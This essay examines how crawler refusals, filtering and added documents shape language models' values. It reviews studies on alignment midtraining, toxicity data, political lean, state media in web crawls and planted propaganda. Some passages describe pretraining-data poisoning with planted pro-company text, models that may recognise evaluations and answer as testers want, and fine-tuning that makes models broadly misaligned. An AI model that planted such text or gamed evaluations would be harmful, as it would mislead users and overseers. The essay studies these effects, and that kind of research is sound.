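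The model pretrained with misaligned examples was the worst of the four after pretraining but did better than the unfiltered model after post-training. Perhaps it had learned what misalignment looks like, which made the behaviour easier to train away. Timing also mattered, as models given misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining were still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, at about 47%.

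### Why adding 1% did more than removing 9%

The filter removed about 50 billion tokens and lowered the misaligned share by 14 points. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents lowered it by 36 points, more than twenty times as much per token.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of each document is about an AI's choices. The filter searched for words, so it caught pages that mentioned neural networks or a company such as OpenAI, as well as pages that used a word like "robot" alongside a word like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues show one of the pages it removed, a news report about a public meeting on military AI. Few such pages describe what an AI would do when it could deceive its developers and get away with it. The synthetic documents focus almost entirely on such situations, and many explain why the AI rejected the tempting option. In a separate trial, the team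 added fiction in which a kindly AI companion joins the characters of old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. This fiction, which was mostly plot and scenery, helped much less.

Removing text also leaves the model to rely on the rest of its training data. The filtered model had seen almost no examples of AI systems making hard decisions, good or bad. Its answers to personality questions stayed closer to random than the other models' did, which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave. Combining filtering with aligned documents brought the misaligned share down to 4% after pretraining, compared with 9% for aligned documents alone. After post-training, the shares were nearly equal, at 11% and 12%.

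This matters for scraping law because refusals only remove text. The robots.txt filter that Fan and colleagues used to measure the data compliance gap removed 8% of their corpus, nearly as much as Tice's AI filter removed. But their filter removed particular publishers, while Tice's removed almost everything on one subject. When a newspaper refuses scraping, other sites usually still discuss the same topics, so the effect on any one disposition is likely to be smaller than 14 points.

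A developer that notices an unwanted change can also correct it cheaply. Adding half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the very end of pretraining brought the misaligned share down to 1%, though it rose to 14% after post-training. The team paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens with commercial models. When the team used the aligned documents throughout pretraining, the average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45%. The larger difficulty is knowing which disposition to check. If refusals made a model slightly less inclined to consider residents' objections to a new bridge, probably no developer would have a test for it.

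### Toxic text and dangerous knowledge

Removing bad examples from pretraining text can make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

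A model pretrained on a corpus with 10% 4chan text scored 50 on one test (lower is better), compared with 41 for a model pretrained only on clean text. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model scored 27 and the clean model 39. After training on example conversations alone, their scores were nearly the same, at 38 and 39. The benefit of 4chan text began to shrink when it made up more than 10–15% of the corpus.

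Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. They found some support for this: simple classifiers applied to the models' internal representations could tell toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately if the model had been trained on 4chan. Losing the most abusive forums from a corpus would therefore not necessarily produce a politer assistant. The models were very small, though, and toxicity is easier to recognise than most values.

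*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues, presents a method meant to keep the information in harmful web pages without the harm. It uses language models to grade pages on five levels of risk, then rewrites harmful ones to explain what is wrong with them. A page of racist propaganda might become a history lesson about that propaganda. The rewritten pages resemble the aligned documents in Tice's experiment, many of which also describe the bad option and the reasons against it.

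Deleting text works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous technical material, mainly about biological threats, out of pretraining gave openly released models a safeguard that is hard to undo. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about a pathogen, but the knowledge stays in its parameters, and someone who trains the model further can often recover it. A model that was never trained on the material has to learn it from the beginning. The same would hold for harmless facts. If a site's refusal to be scraped removes the only report of when a bridge opened, post-training the model to behave well won't restore the date.

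### Does a model return to what it learned first?

Some researchers think that pretraining keeps a hold on a model even after post-training seems to have changed it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. They then ask what happens to a model that fits a large dataset (the pretraining corpus) and a small one (the alignment examples) when it trains on a little of something else. Under their assumptions, the fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

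change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / (size of dataset i)

In one theory, a model's training datasets behave like springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the smaller dataset is the weaker spring. Tice's models were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 4 billion in the first stage of post-training. If the theory holds, a little further training would damage what they learned from the 4 billion tokens roughly 140 times as much as what they learned in pretraining.

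Ji and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would move back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). They also predicted that models would rebound when the fine-tuning was reversed. To test this, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of unsafe or negative ones. The models that had seen more safe or positive examples scored higher at first and fell faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

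The rebound results are less clear than the theory. Unsafe examples directly train a model to give unsafe answers, so a fall in safety doesn't by itself show that the model is reverting to its pretraining behaviour. The theory also describes a model that fits all its data at once, but developers train on the alignment examples last, which probably gives them more influence than their number suggests. When Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, misalignment rates stayed about the same.

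The evidence from larger models mostly suggests that elasticity is not strong in them. If it is strong, though, the corpus and the laws that shape it matter more than a finished assistant's behaviour indicates.

### The case that post-training dominates

OpenAI repeated Tice's experiment at a larger scale in March 2026, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of Tice's aligned or misaligned documents. Developers call training between pretraining and post-training "midtraining." All the copies then went through post-training that teaches a model to reason, including reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

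On Tice's own questions, the three versions (aligned documents, misaligned documents and neither) still scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In ordinary conversations, the models trained on aligned and on misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document made AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject for the model. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks where it could cheat, average scores did not differ significantly.

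In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. They midtrained models on documents about either an AI that follows a charter for sharing out work fairly or an AI that picks the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been midtrained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been midtrained on the other set. But the paper also found that a very small amount of later training could override midtraining in models with up to 110 billion parameters.

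The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed its charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Each had been trained on 190 million tokens supporting its original motive. The charter model may have fallen further because web text contains many people looking for a bargain and nobody following this invented charter, which would fit the elasticity theory. But web text and midtraining both supported the profit model's motive, and the 164 examples still halved its preference for the cheapest crew.

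Several other findings support the same view:

- Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one with aligned examples.
- They also tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. These chose the misaligned option 13–14% of the time, close to the 12% of the model with aligned examples, without the added documents. OLMo's developers used more pretraining text as well as fuller post-training, so both may have helped.
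- *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models they grew from one generation to the next.

Current practice also seems to follow this view. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the corpus. To shape the model's conduct, Beam's developers post-trained a separate copy on safety principles and then had the final model learn from it.

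There is evidence on the other side. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared training on documents about compassion for animals with training on questions and answers of similar content. The documents raised the score on a test of concern for animals to 77%, against 40% for the questions and answers. After some ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 48% and 42%, so a small part of the lead survived. Young describes a 120-billion-parameter model that learned from documents to confine misaligned behaviour to a special mode, which suggests that descriptions can still steer what a large model learns from later training. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which documents about the company's principles improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

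These findings are consistent if pretraining and midtraining mostly determine what post-training leaves open. In the trading experiment, the documents determined the model's motive only while every later example was ambiguous. Anthropic uses documents this way in model spec midtraining. The model trains on explanations of the company's rules and the reasons for them, then on examples of following them, in the hope that it will learn the principle behind the examples and apply it elsewhere. But documents alone may not make a model follow a rule reliably. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples, and the largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter.

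Changes that scraping law makes to the corpus are therefore fairly unlikely to alter the tendencies that developers train for deliberately, such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests. A few thousand post-training examples can outweigh far more pretraining text, and website owners don't control those examples. The corpus probably has more influence over tendencies that nobody trains for, such as which arguments a model gives first when a user asks who should pay for a bridge.

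### What a two-option question can measure

Most of the evidence that pretraining matters comes from questions with two answers, one of them plainly bad. Tice and colleagues checked their questions on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions distinguish good conduct from bad, but it also means that a capable model can tell which answer the researchers want. A low rate of misaligned answers might therefore reflect that recognition more than the model's inclinations. OpenAI raises a similar worry, that documents about AI safety might make models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved.

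A model can also choose an answer on a questionnaire without acting on it. In the trading experiment, the charter models mostly stopped following the charter after the 2% of contrary examples, but they still described and endorsed it in conversation at about the same rate as before, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change.

The effect was also narrow. The aligned documents barely changed the models' scores on general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Because each model cost about $35,000 to train, Tice and colleagues trained each one only once, so they could not measure how much two identical runs would differ by chance.

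None of these experiments removed text because its owner had refused scraping. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without pages whose owners had refused, but tested only the models' knowledge, so the effect of real refusals on a model's dispositions remains unmeasured.

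## In which direction would tighter access move a model's values?

Tighter access would probably shift the text that models learn from towards sources that don't refuse crawlers. Unreliable news sites refuse crawlers less often than reliable ones, and state broadcasters that governments control seem to refuse them less often than those that governments don't control. It is much less certain that a model's values would shift too, because developers filter the text, add to it and post-train the model.

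### How uneven refusal changes the mix

In an invented example, a corpus contains 100 documents about a political dispute, 90 from reliable sites and 10 from unreliable ones. Sites that refuse crawlers supplied 60% of the reliable documents and 10% of the unreliable ones, and the developer honours every refusal.

| | Before | Refused | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable documents | 90 | 54 | 36 |
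| Unreliable documents | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Unreliable share | 10% | | 20% |

The unreliable share doubles even though the corpus lost an unreliable document. In general, if sites refuse a fraction r of the reliable documents and u of the unreliable ones:

unreliable per reliable document, after = unreliable per reliable document, before × (1 − u) / (1 − r)

Here that is 1/9 × 0.9/0.4 = 1/4, or one unreliable document for every four reliable ones. If both groups refused at the same rate, the mix would stay the same however much text disappeared.

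The example's refusal rates are close to those that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured for sites that refuse at least one AI crawler. A developer with a single crawler loses less text. For example, about 52% of reputable news sites refuse GPTBot and under 5% of misinformation sites do, which would raise the unreliable share from 10% to about 18%. If only 1% of documents were unreliable to start with, the example's refusals would raise the share to 2.2%.

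These figures suggest that a model might absorb more false claims, but they give little evidence of whether its values would move left or right. The reputable group combines outlets rated left of centre, centrist and right of centre, so the figures don't show which political side refuses access more often.

### What could restore the balance

Quality filters might remove the unreliable documents, but developers don't usually build them to check facts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that developers typically train these filters on signals such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. A fluent, well-organised article full of false claims could therefore pass.

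Licences would help more directly. If the developer in the example licensed a third of the refused reliable documents, it would have 54 reliable and 9 unreliable documents, and the unreliable share would fall to 14%. Reposted copies would lower it further, since Fan and colleagues found that many passages from refusing sites still appear elsewhere. But people also repost propaganda, so reposting doesn't add only reliable text.

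### State media in English web crawls

The clearest real case of uneven refusal concerns state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted these outlets' pages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl text. It then used the State Media Monitor database to separate state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

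In English crawls from 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages. Their share rose to about 60% in late 2016, when the number of their pages more than doubled, and stayed there until mid-2024. It then climbed to 93% by mid-2025. During this second rise, the controlled outlets' page counts changed far less, while the independent outlets' counts fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out. By the formula above, a rise from 60% to 93% means that controlled outlets kept about nine times as large a fraction of their pages as independent ones did, compared with 2.25 times in the invented example.

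Li and colleagues infer the cause from page counts and acknowledge that other changes in what Common Crawl collects could affect the trend. A few big broadcasters, such as the BBC, probably supply many of the independent pages, so a handful of decisions could explain much of the fall. The team also applied 2025 control ratings to every year, but the share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 ratings. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the corpus as a whole barely changed. The shift would matter mainly for questions that state outlets cover heavily and others cover little.

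### Do models adopt the leanings of their text?

Feng, Park and colleagues tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued each model's pretraining on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. They then gave the models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place people on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

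The models generally moved toward their new text, but mostly by small amounts. Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on the social scale, and news moved it by 0.64. Left-leaning Reddit posts had an unusually large effect, moving it from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. These shifts are probably upper estimates of the effect of refusals, because the partisan text came last in training and no post-training followed.

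Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) later studied larger models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using language models to classify samples of the text behind OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.7 to 2.6 times in pretraining text and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in OLMo 3's post-training text. The researchers also compared each dataset's balance of opinion on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the answers of the model trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, and was already present in OLMo 3 before post-training.

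The correlation is weak evidence that the text caused the answers. The four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what changing the data would do.

Their counts suggest that refusals are unlikely to reverse the political balance. In OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, 3.84% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. To make the two equal, refusals would have to remove about 43% of the left-leaning documents and none of the right-leaning ones.

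The evidence of a causal effect is stronger for Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for passages from news articles scripted by China's Publicity Department and articles from an app that promotes official ideology. About 1.64% of the pages matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked official sites would still collect most of this text.

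The researchers then continued pretraining copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different kinds of Chinese text and gave each copy ordinary English post-training. They asked the models in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also raised the rate, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the model trained on the largest amount of scripted news called China a democratic country.

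Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text before, so there was little to offset the new articles. Commercial models train on far more, but they show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free, though other differences between the countries could explain this.

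Waight and colleagues connect their results to access, because state outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers charge readers and, like The New York Times, sue AI companies. But their experiment added state media to a model's training and did not remove independent journalism, so it doesn't measure what happens when publishers refuse access. They audited models from 2023 and 2024, and Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. This shows that the models have learned the phrases, but not that their answers favor the views in them.

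### Planted propaganda

Anyone who wants to influence models can also put text on the web for crawlers to find. Graf and colleagues estimated that text planted on other people's pages could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a filtered corpus, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large open corpus. If reliable sites refuse crawlers and the planted text stays, its share grows, as the unreliable share did in the invented example.

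Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model assigned a sentence a higher probability when it praised the favoured company.

| Planted share of tokens | Rise in the largest model after pretraining | Rise left after post-training |
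|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Post-training removed most of the effect in the largest model, even though it contained nothing about the companies. In the smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained at the highest dose. If post-training keeps removing more of the effect as models grow, planted opinions would have little effect on a modern assistant. However, the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Many developers now rewrite pages with a language model, which is a weaker defence because about two-thirds of planted claims of this kind survived it.

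Some developers remove propaganda themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a Russian propaganda network's false claims in about a third of their responses. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so the audit doesn't show how much training contributed.

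### Old books and outdated views

A developer that used only open collections would face a different problem, because many of the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus express views that few people would defend now. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett and colleagues propose classifying and filtering such text, and point out that existing toxicity classifiers, which were trained on web text, do badly on the style and vocabulary of older writing.

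Models trained only on old text show the extreme case. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained Polish models from scratch on text from before 1918. It prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The larger one invented population statistics. When the larger model continued a neutral phrase, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, so they show that the models can produce such text but not how often they do. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a Classical Chinese model, likewise warns that the model reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

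Post-training could probably hide much of this. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They wanted to keep the period's outlook, and they argue that ordinary post-training would bring in modern language and attitudes. So they built every training answer from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words. For a developer who wants a modern assistant, the effect they were avoiding would be useful.

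Current open collections are also less extreme than these corpora because they mix old books with recent text. Even so, old books might make a model's social views more conservative. Feng and colleagues found that BERT and its variants, early models that relied heavily on books, gave more conservative answers than the GPT models, which learned mainly from web pages. They suggest the books as one explanation, but also note that the later GPT models were trained partly with human feedback.

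### English and other languages

Excluding sites that refused crawling removed about 8% of Apertus's English tokens and 4% of its tokens in other languages. In a corpus that was 60% English, losses like these would raise the share of other languages from 40% to about 41%. Developers change the language mix far more when they decide which users to serve.

Models' answers show different political leanings in different languages. On the scale in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), where zero is neutral, multilingual models averaged −2.49 in Portuguese, −1.10 in English and 1.36 in Thai, although many languages' results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its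 moderation rules all at once.

The risk is greatest in small languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese ones. Controlled outlets account for about 60% of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. If a few independent sites refused crawlers, the balance of political text in such a language could change. State media supply a similar share of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages as of the Belarusian ones, 7.7%, but all of those pages come from independent outlets. If those outlets refused crawlers, the corpus would lose text but would not lean more towards a government.

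### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to compare the values of models trained with and without opted-out pages, or the values of a model trained only on open text with those of a model trained on the web. A suitable experiment would train four kinds of model that differ only in their corpus:

- the full web corpus
- the same corpus without the pages of sites that refuse
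- the same corpus without an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, to separate the effect of which text is missing from the effect of having less of it
- open text only, for which *The Common Pile v0.1* is a natural choice

The researchers would train several copies of each of the four models to allow for chance differences, and test every copy before and after identical post-training. At the $35,000 a model that Tice's team paid, three copies of each would cost about $420,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

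This design has a precedent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. To allow controlled comparisons, its makers also released a modern counterpart, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists as having the same architecture and amount of training computation.

The choice of questions would matter as much as the training. Ceron and colleagues put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, in 72 versions and 30 times each, to test whether its opinions were consistent. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses twelve moral questions that make sense both in 1930 and today, which would suit the model trained on open text. The experiment would also need open-ended questions, such as who should pay for a new bridge, and a count of each side's arguments in the answers. It should include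 at least one small language, since the effect is likely to be largest there.

### Do developers' own choices matter more?

Sceptics can argue that these effects are minor compared with what developers do on purpose. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and no change in crawling would undo those rules. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot's software had steered it towards one political topic. Post-training may also push models in one direction without developers intending it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment itself draws models to the left.

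Post-training probably strengthens the lean. OLMo 3's post-training examples lean further left than its corpus, and the stance in the first set is stronger on five of the eight policy issues. But the model already leans the same way before post-training, so post-training can't be the only source.

The sceptics have a stronger case that any shift would be small. Tice's experiments suggest that a developer could correct a known lean with little effort, and ordinary post-training removed most of the planted preference in Graf's largest model. The few per cent of text that refusals remove looks small compared with these interventions.

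Their argument is weaker for leans that developers haven't looked for. Even after full post-training, commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the gap was wider in the larger models. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this. A developer that tests its assistant's politics mainly in English could easily miss a similar lean in Belarusian.
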